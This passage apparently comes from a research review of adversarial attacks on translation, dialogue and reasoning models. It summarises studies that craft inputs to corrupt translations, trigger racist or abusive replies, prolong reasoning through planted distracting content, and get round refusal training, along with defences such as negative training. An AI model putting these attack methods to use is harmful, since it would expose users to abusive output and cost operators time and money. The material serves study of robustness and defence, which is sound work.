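| Letter swaps | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unconstrained attack damages the translation most, but by this measure it damages the French source just as much. Restricting the replacements to nearest neighbours preserves only slightly more of the source and damages the translation much less. Only letter swaps consistently scored above 1 across the languages and models Michel and colleagues tried.

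Letter swaps work because they leave a word recognisable to a reader but not to the translation model. A model with a vocabulary of whole words treats every misspelling as the same unknown word. When Michel and colleagues used a vocabulary of word fragments, the target loss from letter swaps fell from 0.236 to 0.198. They acknowledge that the measure also favours these edits, since a word with two letters swapped still shares many character sequences with the original. On a score that accounts for synonyms, the nearest-neighbour inputs were more faithful than the letter swaps for Czech and German, but not for French.

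One successful attack misspelled three words in a French sentence about reinvesting money in lawsuits. The translation shrank to "de plus.", which is still in French. Source similarity was 0.81 and target loss was 0.84, so S was 1.65. Another attack misspelled two words in "C'était en Juillet 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969." The target loss was 0 even though the month had disappeared. The reference translation began with "This is", and matching those words may have made up for the missing month.

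The same test applies to one of Cheng and colleagues' best-known examples. The original sentence begins "north korea is entering its fourth winter of chronic food shortages", and the model summarizes it as "north korea enters fourth winter of food shortages". The attacker wants the summary to contain "police" and "arrest". The attack changes the opening to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the summary becomes "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages".

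Suppose we measure similarity by counting unchanged words. The input keeps 28 of its 30 words, so its source similarity is 0.93. The summary keeps six of its eight words, so its loss is 0.25 if we use the original summary as the reference. S is 0.93 + 0.25 = 1.18, and the attack passes.

On the human rating scale, however, the attack fails. The scale assigns 0 to any pair in which one sentence is meaningless, and both the altered input and the new summary are close to nonsense. Source similarity is therefore 0 and target loss is 1, so S is exactly 1. This result seems better, because "detectives" and "apprehended" are near-synonyms of the words the attacker wanted, and the model's summary included the content of the altered sentence.

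Cheng and colleagues interpret the example differently. They point out that the attack replaced words with ones that occur alongside the keywords in the training data, rather than with the keywords themselves. In their view, the model has learned this association but doesn't focus on the right parts of the input. That may be true, but this example can't establish it, because the input does mention an arrest. Their other two published examples for these keywords also insert "detectives" or "cops". Sadrizadeh and colleagues found something similar when they required the French word "programme". The older attack changed "rescue package" to "rescue Programs", and the translator correctly wrote about rescue programmes.

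Validity also matters in adversarial training, where developers train a model further on adversarial inputs paired with the desired output. Michel and colleagues paired altered French sentences with the original English translations, which teaches the model to translate incorrectly if the alteration has changed the meaning. When they trained only on altered sentences, unrestricted replacements lowered the score on ordinary French from 55.7 to 53.4, while letter swaps left it almost unchanged at 55.6. Training on letter swaps also reduced the damage from new letter-swap attacks from 23.6% to 15.7%, but training on unrestricted replacements made the model slightly more vulnerable to new attacks of the same kind.

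### Replies that change too much or too little

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested for two opposite faults. An over-sensitive model changes its reply when the user's meaning has not changed, while an over-stable model keeps the same reply when the meaning has changed. For example, an over-stable assistant still brings coffee when "I want some coffee" is changed to "I don't want some coffee."

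Their main experiments used the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of a million technical-support conversations. They compared the technical verbs, such as "install", in each generated reply with those in the actual human reply. The activity F1 score combines the share of the model's verbs that were in the human reply with the share of the human's verbs that the model produced. The main model scored 5.94 out of 100 on ordinary conversations. This was better than earlier models, but its replies rarely matched the human ones to begin with.

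The table shows the activity F1 before and after adversarial training. Each row uses a separate model, trained further on the change in that row.

| Change to the conversation | Reply should | F1 before training | F1 after training | F1 after training, ordinary input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring words | Stay | 6.10 | 6.47 | 6.42 |
| Drop common words | Stay | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 |
| Replace words with synonyms | Stay | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
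| Paraphrase whole sentences | Stay | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Add grammar mistakes | Stay | 5.60 | 5.93 | 6.05 |
| Add a negation | Change | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Replace a word with its opposite | Change | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |

Paraphrasing whole sentences did the most damage, cutting the score from 5.94 to 4.25. However, human raters gave the paraphrases an average of only 3.26 out of 5, and Niu and Bansal note that the paraphrases sometimes lost information. In their sample, a remark that a file is not needed "unless it is" becomes "not necessary until it is". Part of the drop may therefore be a reasonable response to a changed message.

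Adding a negation should have lowered the score, because a suitable reply to the new message ought to differ from the original human reply. The score stayed at 6.06, and Niu and Bansal concluded that the model was ignoring the change. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the model's replies changed about as much as they did after a harmless edit. Their similarity to the old replies was 0.69 after adding a negation and 0.71 after swapping neighbouring words. A negation also need not change the technical verbs in a reply, since a helper would talk about installing Ubuntu both to someone who can install it and to someone who can't.

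A second experiment gives much clearer evidence of over-stability. Two chatbots each held a private list and had to find the one entry that both lists contained. They could send messages or guess an entry, and each could see the other's guesses. They succeeded in 94% of games. Niu and Bansal then replaced every word in the messages with random words, except for the names of items on the lists, and the bots succeeded in 95%. With completely random messages they still succeeded in 82%, because the guesses revealed information. The bots relied almost entirely on names and guesses, which a test of fluency or of success rate on ordinary games would not have shown.

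The two faults need different training. For over-sensitivity, Niu and Bansal paired each altered message with the original reply, which teaches the model to treat both messages alike. For over-stability, the original reply is exactly what the model should avoid, so they added a penalty:

penalty = max(0, M + log P(reply | altered message) − log P(reply | original message))

They set M to 0.1, so the penalty is zero when the original reply is at least 10.5% more likely after the original message than after the altered one (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105).

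Training on all five harmless changes together raised the score on ordinary conversations to 6.74. In a comparison of 100 replies, people preferred the new model's reply 49% of the time and the old model's 28%. Training on negations lowered the score on negated messages to 5.01, as intended, but for ordinary messages people preferred the old model's replies by 41% to 34%. With one rater for each comparison, a difference of that size could be chance. A lower F1 also shows only that the replies had moved away from the original, which could happen if the model wrote something irrelevant.

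### Long and irrelevant replies

Niu and Bansal altered messages throughout a conversation, but an attacker who joins a chat can usually change only their own next message. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation*, argue that this makes dialogue models harder to disturb than translators. The model also reads the chat history and, in their tests, a short description of the character it should play. If ten earlier sentences are about food, changing one word in the eleventh still leaves the model plenty of evidence about what to say.

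The DGSlow attack is designed to make replies long as well as inaccurate. It uses one loss to lower the probability of a reference reply and another to lower the probability of the end marker. Reply length is sensitive to the end marker's probability. If that probability were the same value p at every step, replies would average 1/p tokens, so halving p would double their average length.

DGSlow uses the gradients of both losses to find influential words in the user's message. A language model suggests replacements, and the attack discards antonyms, ungrammatical sentences and messages that differ too much from the original. It changes at most five words. It ranks candidates by the length of the reply divided by the model's total confidence in the words of the reference reply, so a message scores higher if it makes the reply longer or the reference less likely.

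Li and colleagues attacked three small pre-trained models on four conversation datasets. When they attacked DialoGPT on a dataset that mixes several conversational skills, its average reply grew from 16 tokens to 26 and its BLEU score fell from 14.5 to 9.1. Older attacks that aimed only at accuracy left BLEU between 13.7 and 14.5. This is consistent with the argument about chat history, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would run the same attack with and without the history.

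DGSlow's reported success rate was 71% in this test and ranged from 48% to 98% across all the models and datasets. These figures depend on a generous rule, under which an attack succeeded if the message stayed similar enough to the original and the average of three quality scores fell by any amount. Under the same rule, the older attacks succeeded on 30% to 39% of messages in the DialoGPT test, though they hardly changed the average BLEU score.

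The two goals also overlap in how they are measured. BLEU depends on the share of the output's word sequences that appear in the reference, so extra words can lower the score even if the reply contains everything in the reference. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks a chatbot what it likes to eat. After two small changes to the message, the chatbot still says that it likes fish, pasta and steak, but adds that it talks a lot on IRC, an online chat network. This remark, which comes from its character description and the earlier conversation, makes the reply longer and less relevant.

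Adding the accuracy goal to the length goal helped by varying amounts. Against one model, DGSlow had a success rate of 48% on one dataset and 98% on another, compared with 46% and 90% for a version with only the length goal. Some messages also worked on models they had not been made for, with success rates of 47% to 67% on one set of conversations. This matters because DGSlow needs white-box access to create the messages, but transferred messages could work against models whose internals the attacker can't see.

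### Rewording questions to current language models

Current language models write far better than the systems in these early experiments, so researchers now use fluent rewordings instead of awkward word substitutions. They have also tightened the rule for what counts as the same question. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *SECA* that similarity is too loose a requirement. "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" is almost identical to "What is the value of p in 24 = 3p?", but the answers are 12 and 8. "Which number gives 24 when doubled?" looks quite different from the first question but has the same answer.

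They therefore required the reworded question to be equivalent to the original. Each must imply the other, the rewording must not add or omit essential information, and both must have the same correct answer. In their attack, one language model generates rewordings and another checks these conditions. The attack keeps the rewordings that most increase the probability of a chosen wrong answer, then rewords those again. It needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients.

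Liang and colleagues tested 347 multiple-choice questions on which every target model rated the correct answer as most likely. They counted an attack as successful if the model chose a wrong option and gave a false or unfaithful explanation at least once in 30 attempts.

| Model | Original wording | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 37% |

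The first column matters because a model that samples its answers may eventually pick a wrong one even without an attack. The rewording accounts for the difference, which is still large at 18 to 32 percentage points. Two small commercial models, GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, failed on the original questions less than 10% of the time in most subjects, and the attack added at least 20 points in most of them. Successful rewordings tended to be longer and use more varied vocabulary.

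Some of these rewordings probably changed the question. Liang and colleagues report almost no violations of equivalence, but they measured this with the same model that had approved the rewordings during the attack. When two people checked a sample, they rejected 23% and 32% of the pairs that the model had accepted. The true effect of meaning-preserving changes is therefore probably smaller than the effect reported in the table.

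Many deployed systems retrieve documents and instruct the model to answer from them, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) tested whether rewording a question could make a model depart from its document. They kept the document fixed and changed only the question, so a failure could not come from retrieving the wrong text. They also used greedy decoding, which rules out random variation between attempts.

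The results varied greatly between datasets. GPT-5-mini faithfully answered 100% of the original questions in a broad set about people, places and events. After the strongest attack, 76% of the questions still had a faithful answer and an equivalent rewording. The figure fell from 94% to 72% for questions about financial documents, and from 72% to 22% for FaithEval. Each dataset had 100 examples, so differences of a few points between models could be due to chance, but a drop of 50 points is too large for chance to explain.

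FaithEval uses deliberately false documents, and a faithful model has to answer from them even when they contradict common knowledge. If a rewording makes the model give the true answer from memory, the test counts this as a hallucination. GPT-5-mini already gave unfaithful answers to 28% of the original questions. These errors resemble the over-stability that Niu and Bansal looked for, since the facts in front of the model have changed but its answer has not. The drop to 22% shows that the model's reliance on a document is fragile, but it doesn't measure the share of ordinary questions that GPT-5-mini answers correctly after an attack.

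Other failures were answers that the user could not use. When Sharma and colleagues had access to the model's internals or probabilities, most of their attacks tried to make the model say it could not answer. Giving up, hedging or claiming insufficient information was the most common failure in these tests. With black-box access, where a judge model scored each reply instead, mistakes in reasoning appeared in 29% to 36% of successful attacks and abstentions in 23%. A user may try again after getting no answer but may not notice a confident mistake.

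Effective attacks have changed considerably since *Seq2Sick*. On FaithEval with Llama-3.1-8B, a gradient-guided attack that replaced individual tokens succeeded on 24% of the questions the model had originally answered faithfully, and a synonym attack succeeded on 11%. Rewording the whole question succeeded on 61%, and leaving it intact but adding at most three tokens at the end succeeded on 64%. Sharma and colleagues restricted the token and synonym attacks to replacements that kept the question similar, but the resulting questions were still often unnatural.

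The attacks search for the worst wording they can find, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary change of wording causes a mistake. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on faithfulness. To estimate the everyday error rate, a developer would need a sample of how customers actually phrase their questions. The tests do show that a correct answer to one wording is poor evidence that a model will answer the others correctly. Sharma and colleagues found no general relation between model size and vulnerability, but they describe the models they tested as small and non-reasoning, and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

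### Inputs that prolong reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are often far longer than the reply. An attacker could therefore add much more text than the extra ten tokens that DGSlow drew from a small chatbot. Even without an attack, such models can reason at unnecessary length. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of long and repetitive reasoning about 2 + 3.

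Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, optimised inputs to exploit this tendency. On two sets of problems, these made the models' reasoning three to nine times as long, while performance stayed about the same. The inputs also increased the computation used by other models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, whose weights were not public.

An attack that only increases computing time would count as a failure under Michel and colleagues' criterion, because the output keeps its meaning. The extra computing time still costs the operator money and keeps users waiting. Testers who check only whether the answer is right will miss the attack.

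*Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes an attack that disturbs the logical structure of a problem, because reasoning models tend to go on for too long when information is missing or inconsistent. An evolutionary search repeatedly alters problems and keeps those that produce the longest and most hesitant reasoning. The attack needs only black-box access, and problems developed on a small model also worked on large commercial ones. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, the largest increase was to 26.1 times the normal length.

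Some extra reasoning is reasonable when a change to a problem introduces a contradiction, because a careful solver should take time to find the flaw. Problems from which people had removed a premise by hand are therefore a more informative comparison than the originals. The attack also produced longer outputs than the hand-edited problems did, so the models were doing more than responding to an ordinary gap in the question. A good model would point out the flaw or ask for the missing fact.

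The text that causes the delay doesn't have to come from the user. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes OverThink, an attack that places distracting problems in public content that an application will later read. The model spends tokens on these problems but still answers the user's question correctly, so the user sees only a slow reply and has no reason to suspect that content. The overhead reached 46 times the normal amount when the attacker used the same distraction for many contexts, and 7.8 times when the attacker adapted it to the context.

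These multiples are hard to compare. The figures 26.1 and 46 are maxima, whereas ReasoningBomb, another attack in the survey, produced 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as harmless questions did. This implies that answers to harmless questions averaged roughly 2,700 to 3,100 tokens. A multiple of 26 on a short answer could cost an operator less than a multiple of six on a long one, so estimating the bill requires the number of tokens as well as the ratio.

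An attack that wastes time by lengthening a model's reasoning may also cause mistakes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies in which accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning, then peaks and declines. Si and colleagues found similar performance after a three- to ninefold increase, but the two findings are compatible because the peak may come at different lengths for different models and problems.

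The simplest defence is to limit the number of reasoning tokens, but a limit low enough to contain an attack may also stop the model before it has solved a difficult problem. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that keeps re-examining its own conclusions from reasoning that repeats the same words in a loop, and argues that existing limits and early-stopping rules do not identify which is happening. Its proposed method, RADAR, uses patterns in the model's attention (how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones) to decide when to intervene. The evaluation measures both how well RADAR suppresses attacks and how much useful reflection it preserves.

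## Attacks that make the system say something harmful

He and Glass argued that a helpful assistant should not abuse its users whatever they type, so the trigger inputs they searched for did not have to stay close to a normal message. An attack on output quality, by contrast, has to preserve the input's meaning, because a translation is wrong only in relation to its source.

### A list of forbidden replies

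He and Glass wrote 200 malicious sentences, such as "shut up" and "i order you", and extended them to 1,000 with small variations such as "oh shut up" and "well shut up". They used whole sentences because one word rarely makes a reply malicious. For example, "killing" is harmless in "killing a process". They chose dialogue over translation because "I will kill you" may be the correct translation of a threat in the source.

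The list is a rough measure of harm. It includes "that's enough", "give me a break" and "i can not help you", which are acceptable in many conversations. Many entries are also variants of one another, so a single weakness in a model can count as several successes.

He and Glass used 500 random sequences of common words as a second control, alongside their list of normal replies. The search found no inputs that made the model produce any of these sequences. If it had, its success with insults would have meant little, because the model could then be made to write anything.

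The models' training data came from three collections of conversations. Ubuntu (technical support) and Switchboard (recorded telephone calls on set topics) are mostly friendly, while OpenSubtitles (film subtitles) contains plenty of threats and abuse.

For a target reply y of m words and an input x of n words, the search minimises

L(x; y) = −(1/m) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) + λ R(x)

The first term falls as the words of the target become more likely. R(x) is the plausibility term, which measures how unlikely a separate language model finds the input:

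R(x) = −(1/n) Σ log P_LM(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Setting λ to 0 allows any input, and setting it to 1 favours inputs a user might plausibly type. Once a target word is likely enough, the search gives it almost no weight and concentrates on words that are still too unlikely.

### Greedy hits and sampling hits

He and Glass called a successful attack a hit. In a greedy hit, the model writes exactly the target sentence under greedy decoding. In a sampling hit, the target only has to be likely enough, even if the model never produces it in the test.

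The threshold for "likely enough" is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of real replies in its test conversations. For one of the Ubuntu models, this corresponds to a probability of about 2% per word. The weaker kind of sampling hit requires the target's words to reach this level on average, and the stronger kind requires every word to reach it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.0005 and 0.4 to the words of "i will kill you" and 0.5 to the end marker. The geometric mean of these five probabilities, which corresponds to the average of their logarithms, is about 0.08. The sentence is therefore a hit on average, but it fails the stronger test because the probability of "kill" is only 0.0005.

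The results below are for models with an attention mechanism. They give the share of the 1,000 malicious targets for which the search found a trigger input.

| Training conversations | Greedy hit | Average hit, any input | Every-word hit, any input | Average hit, plausible input | Every-word hit, plausible input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 57.7% | 16.7% | 49.2% | 10.2% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 20.8% | 0.1% | 19.6% | 0% |
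| OpenSubtitles | 6.6% | 73.5% | 29.4% | 60.8% | 9.8% |

Under greedy decoding, the search found no inputs that made the models trained on friendly conversations produce any of the malicious sentences. The same search found inputs for 82.8% of the normal Ubuntu replies, so this result is much better evidence than the same result from the earlier method, which rounded to the nearest word. It doesn't prove that no trigger exists, because the search failed to find inputs for about a sixth of the normal replies, where it should have succeeded.

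Only an exhaustive search can prove that no input makes a model write a given string, and He and Glass ran one on a toy model that predicted the spelling of the next word in a text. They tried every input of six characters from a set of 33 symbols, about 1.3 billion inputs, and the model never wrote any of 500 malicious strings as its complete output. A real dialogue model has far too many possible inputs for this.

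The Switchboard model's low rates may be due to how little its replies depended on what the other speaker had said, rather than to a safer design. Giving it the input lowered its perplexity only from 42.0 to 40.7, compared with a drop from 61.7 to 51.0 for the Ubuntu model. He and Glass suggested that a stronger link between input and reply makes a model easier to manipulate, which would mean that making a chatbot more responsive also gives an attacker more control over it.

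The plausibility term made the inputs more grammatical, but the attack succeeded less often. The term averages over the words of an input, so text full of common filler can pass. One of the Switchboard inputs, for example, began with the same word five times in a row.

### How likely is a likely insult?

A sentence can count as a sampling hit even when the model is very unlikely to produce it. A five-token sentence that only just meets the Ubuntu threshold has a total probability of about one in 340 million, so a user who sent the trigger input once would almost certainly get a different reply.

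Any single real reply is just as improbable, because there are so many ways to answer a message. The hit shows that the model gives the insult about the same average probability per word as the replies people gave. The every-word test is stricter, since an ordinary reply usually contains some words with below-average probability. A well-trained model ought to give an unprovoked threat a much lower probability than a suitable answer.

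The probability of one target also understates the total risk. A trigger that raises the probability of "i will kill you" may raise the probability of thousands of other threats not on the list. The hit rates don't measure how often a user would see any of them. To measure that, a tester would have to sample many replies to each trigger and count the abusive ones.

More than 70% of the Ubuntu targets that passed the every-word test with a plausible input appeared nowhere in the training conversations, even inside a longer sentence. He and Glass traced "i will kill you" to ordinary talk about killing processes and to jokes about someone's mother killing them for wiping her computer. The model had combined familiar pieces into a grammatical sentence, and its training had never taught it to avoid any sentence. Removing abusive messages from the data would therefore not have been enough to prevent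 such outputs.

### Finding inputs from the replies alone

In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) attacked a dialogue model using only its replies, without the gradients that He and Glass needed. They trained a second model to take a desired reply and write a message that might produce it.

They first sent 160,000 Twitter posts to the dialogue model, recorded its replies and trained the second model on the resulting pairs. They then improved the second model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the dialogue model's reply was similar to the desired one. To attack, they used it to generate up to 200 candidate messages for each target, tried them all and kept the best. The attack needs only black-box access, but preparing it takes many queries, which the operator of a public chatbot might notice.

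Liu and colleagues reported success rates of roughly 80% to 100% when they required a similarity of 0.5 between the reply and the target, which is a low threshold. They took real tweets as targets and, without any attack, gave the model the messages those tweets had answered. The replies had an average similarity of 0.44 to targets of one to three words, 0.52 to those of four to six words and 0.57 to those of seven to ten words, so two of the three averages already exceeded the threshold. The attack raised the averages to 0.62, 0.69 and 0.73, and these increases measure its effect better than the success rates do.

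The similarity score compares the average embeddings of two sentences, so it ignores word order and can miss a contradiction. In one example, the speaker in the target sentence said they were trying to be a good person. The reply scored 0.95, even though it began by denying something before saying that the speaker was trying to be a better person.

The targets in this work were ordinary replies, so it did not directly test harmful output. The same group tested offensive words in a follow-up, *Chat as Expected* (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020). They trained a program to write messages that would make a reply contain a chosen word. It succeeded for 65% of 200 common words but only 30% of 50 malicious or dirty ones, even with twice as many rounds of search and twice as many sampled messages per round.

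The gap could reflect word frequency rather than resistance to offensive language. Liu and colleagues drew the common words from the 800 most frequent in a collection of tweets, and rare words are harder to elicit whether or not they are offensive. A fair comparison would need harmless words that are equally rare. One of their successful attacks produced a refusal to eat something, with a swear word for the food. That response is rude but threatens nobody, which supports He and Glass's decision to use whole sentences.

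### One phrase for many inputs

Wallace and colleagues looked for universal triggers, which anyone could copy and put in front of any input. With such a trigger, an attacker doesn't need the time and skill to search separately for each target or message.

For a classifier, they searched for the trigger with the lowest average loss over many inputs t, where the loss measures how far the model is from a chosen wrong label:

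minimise the average of Loss(wrong label, f(trigger + t))

A text generator poses an extra difficulty. A good language model continues whatever the user has written, so no fixed phrase can force the same sentence after every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed for similar content. They collected a set of racist texts y and searched for a trigger that minimised the average, over texts and user inputs, of

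Σ log(1 − p(yᵢ | trigger, t, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

This sum falls when the words of the racist texts become more likely, but it gives less weight than He and Glass's loss to raising the probability of very unlikely words. Raising a word's probability from 1% to 2% lowers their loss, the negative logarithm, by 0.69, but lowers this one by only 0.01. Raising it from 50% to 51% lowers both by about 0.02. A search for an exact sentence has to make even its least likely words more likely, while a search for similar content can leave some words unlikely.

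The final version needed surprisingly little data. Thirty manually written racist statements of about ten words each worked about as well as a collection of racist tweets, and Wallace and colleagues could leave user inputs out of the search.

The researchers attacked the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters (adjustable weights). Their search produced a six-token phrase that made no sense to a reader but included the name of a racial group. They drew 100 texts from the model with this phrase as the whole input, and labeled 63 of them as containing an explicitly racist statement. With only the group's name as input, the rate was 2%, so the nonsense around the name caused most of the effect.

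These counts are of text the model wrote, so they are more direct evidence than He and Glass's sampling hits. They do not measure how reliably the trigger worked in front of a user's text, because none of the 100 samples included user text. Wallace and colleagues also published racist continuations of harmless user inputs, but a few chosen examples can't establish a rate. Their often-quoted figure of 98% covers all texts that were racial, offensive or both, including some that mentioned race without being racist.

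The same phrase produced explicit racism in 58% of samples from a GPT-2 model three times as large. With 100 samples from each model, the difference from the smaller model's 63% could be chance. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) gave the phrase unchanged to another developer's model, Meta's OPT-350M, which also produced racist and offensive text.

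Subhash and colleagues tested why the trigger worked. When they put its four words in every order, only 6 of the 24 versions led to coherent racist text. Removing words one at a time weakened the effect. When they replaced the name of the racial group with each of 100 random English words, only 5 led to problematic text. Names of other groups worked, as Wallace and colleagues had also found. The trigger therefore needs both the nonsense and a word that gives the model people to write about.

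Their tentative explanation is that the trigger acts as a compressed stand-in for the texts used to find it. They compared the internal representations of several groups of sentences and found the trigger closer to racist sentences than to positive sentences about the same racial groups. However, triggers for two conspiracy theories, that vaccines are harmful and that the Earth is flat, were close to sentences on both sides of the argument, and the model sometimes wrote in favour of vaccination. A trigger may be better at setting the topic than the opinion. The evidence comes from three triggers, and the distances depend on a method that reduces hundreds of dimensions to fewer, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

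### Triggers that read like conversation

A developer can easily detect nonsense by measuring the perplexity of each incoming message, and can reject messages that a person would be unlikely to write. Nonsense is also hard to use against a voice assistant, because speech recognition tends to turn sounds into ordinary language.

*Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) used perplexity under GPT-2 to measure how unnatural the attack messages were in conversations between two copies of the dialogue model DialoGPT. Messages had a perplexity of about 39 without an attack, compared with around ten million for universal triggers. Adding a plausibility term to the search, much as He and Glass had done, reduced this only to about ten thousand.

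They then had a dialogue model write the attack. They found single-word triggers and gave each one, along with the conversation so far, to the model, which built a message around it. This produced ten candidate messages. Three classifiers scored them for toxicity (rude, hateful or threatening language), and the attacker sent the candidate that best met a chosen rule. These messages had a perplexity of about 160, and human raters found them more fluent and more relevant to the conversation than the other triggers.

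Mehrabi and colleagues ran 100 conversations, half on neutral topics and half on more sensitive ones, and attacked in the third turn. According to human raters, the natural messages drew a toxic reply about 20% of the time, similar to the rate for the nonsense triggers. The attack worked on neutral topics as well as sensitive ones.

The choice of message mattered a great deal. The table gives average toxicity scores from Perspective API, one of the three classifiers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

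| Message the attacker sends | Toxicity of the message | Toxicity of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic candidate | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Least toxic candidate above the classifiers' threshold | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Least toxic candidate overall | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The best natural attack was therefore a fluent but abusive message, "imperceptible" only in its grammar. A perplexity filter might let it through, but a toxicity filter on the user's messages could catch it. The least toxic candidates would pass both filters, but they were the weakest attack.

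Even so, the result has some bearing on ordinary use, because people do swear at chatbots, and someone who happens to type an angry message could get the same reply as an attacker. People are much less likely to type a nonsense trigger by accident.

### Repairing a toxic reply

Mehrabi and colleagues proposed a defence that checks the system's draft reply with a classifier. If the classifier rates the draft as toxic, the system identifies the word that contributed most to that rating. It then estimates which word in the user's message did most to produce the toxic word, hides the user's word from the model and generates a new reply. It repeats the process until the classifier accepts the reply.

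The defence removed 100% of toxic replies according to Toxic-bert, the classifier it uses. This is almost guaranteed, because the system keeps trying until Toxic-bert classifies the reply as non-toxic. Mehrabi and colleagues also applied one round of the defence to GPT-2, using 100,000 text openings that often lead to toxic continuations. The number of toxic outputs fell by 81% according to Toxic-bert, but by only 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to a third classifier. Although these openings were not adversarial, the gap shows that a defence can score much better when it is evaluated with the classifier it uses.

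They also attacked DialoGPT by hand and got toxic replies in 10% of attempts. One round of the defence reduced these by 70%.

A simpler defence changes the subject whenever the draft is toxic. It also scored 100% with Toxic-bert, but raters found its replies irrelevant. They rated the word-hiding defence's replies as more relevant and more fluent, although this comparison covered only 27 conversations per method.

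Hiding the attacker's original trigger word removed only 75% of the toxic replies to the strongest natural attack. The dialogue model had written a whole message around that word, and the rest of the message could be toxic too. Mehrabi and colleagues also acknowledge that a defence that looks for single words can miss remarks that are cruel without containing any word that is toxic by itself.

### Training a model not to say something

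The word-hiding defence leaves the model unchanged. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) had earlier tried to remove the unwanted replies from the model itself. They wrote that ordinary training supplies only good examples, and they wanted to add bad ones.

For each malicious target, they searched for a trigger input. If they found one, they adjusted the model's weights θ to make the target less likely after that input:

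θ ← θ − α · ∇ log P(target | trigger input)

Here α sets the step size. After each step, they took another in the opposite direction on an ordinary conversation to preserve the model's ability to converse. They repeated this until the target was no longer a hit. They made 20 passes through the list, searching for new triggers on each pass.

To test whether the training generalized, they used a second list of 500 targets not used in training. They also tried adding 2,000 automatically generated paraphrases to the 500 training targets. The rates below are for unseen targets with any input allowed.

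| Training conversations | Kind of hit | Before | After training on 500 targets | After adding 2,000 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | Every word | 12.6% | 2% | 0% |
| Switchboard | Average | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | Every word | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6% |

The reduction is large, and ordinary conversation got only slightly worse. With the paraphrases, perplexity rose from 59.5 to 62.1 on Ubuntu and from 42.8 to 43.5 on Switchboard. But the unseen targets were very similar to the training targets. For example, the training list had "you are stupid" and the test list had "you are so stupid". The same search algorithm was also used for both the training examples and the test, so the zero for Ubuntu means only that this search found nothing. A different search, or a different kind of insult, might still succeed.

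As a side effect, the training began to suppress "i" and "you" in ordinary conversation, because sentences such as "i hate you" consist mostly of common words. He and Glass therefore exempted seven very common tokens from the penalty, so that only "hate" became less likely. Their method has to separate what makes a sentence harmful from what it shares with harmless ones, and developers today face the same task when a model starts to refuse innocent requests.

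### When the model has learned to refuse

Negative training makes a bad reply less likely but doesn't specify a better one. Developers of current dialogue systems also train them on harmful requests paired with refusals. This gives the model a likely alternative to the harmful reply, which changes what an attacker has to do.

GPT-2 and the early dialogue models had no such alternative. The attacker only had to find an input after which harmful text was a likely continuation. If refusals themselves contain nothing harmful, the probability of harmful output from a model that can refuse is

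P(harmful | x) = P(no refusal | x) × P(harmful | x, no refusal)

Suppose that a model would respond to a plainly worded harmful request with harmful text 60% of the time if it never refused (all figures here are invented). After refusal training, it refuses 99% of such requests, so the probability of harmful output falls to 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%. An attacker who disguises the request might reduce the refusal rate to 20%, but the model may then misinterpret the request and produce the harmful content in only 5% of its answers. The probability of harmful output is then 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, which is higher than 0.6% but far below the 60% expected without refusals.

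The two factors conflict. In Mehrabi and colleagues' experiment, the most toxic messages drew the most toxic replies. But for a model trained to refuse, an openly toxic message can also be the clearest sign that it should refuse. An input therefore has to carry enough of the harmful meaning to lead to the harmful output, in a form that the model does not treat as a reason to refuse.

This also changes what a failed attack means. When an early model gave a harmless reply, the harmful one was usually just improbable. A model trained to refuse may be able to write the harmful text but still decline. Its refusal then shows that it detected the harmful request, and a different wording may get a different result. Filters around the model can also make an attack fail. If they blocked nine in ten of the harmful replies in the example, the attacker's 4% would fall to 0.4%.

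A developer can't make a model refuse every request that might be harmful, because harmless requests often resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses every question about poisons can't help a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. Attackers can therefore look for harmful requests that closely resemble ones the model should answer.

Refusal training had not closed off these attacks by 2025, when the NIST taxonomy still included ways round it such as Crescendo's gradual approach.

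## Why worse output and harmful output need different tests

An output-quality test compares replies. If two inputs have the same meaning, a good model should give equivalent replies to both. Writing x ~ x′ for inputs with the same meaning, M(x) for the model's reply to x, and ≈ for equivalent replies, the condition is

for every x and x′ with x ~ x′: M(x) ≈ M(x′)

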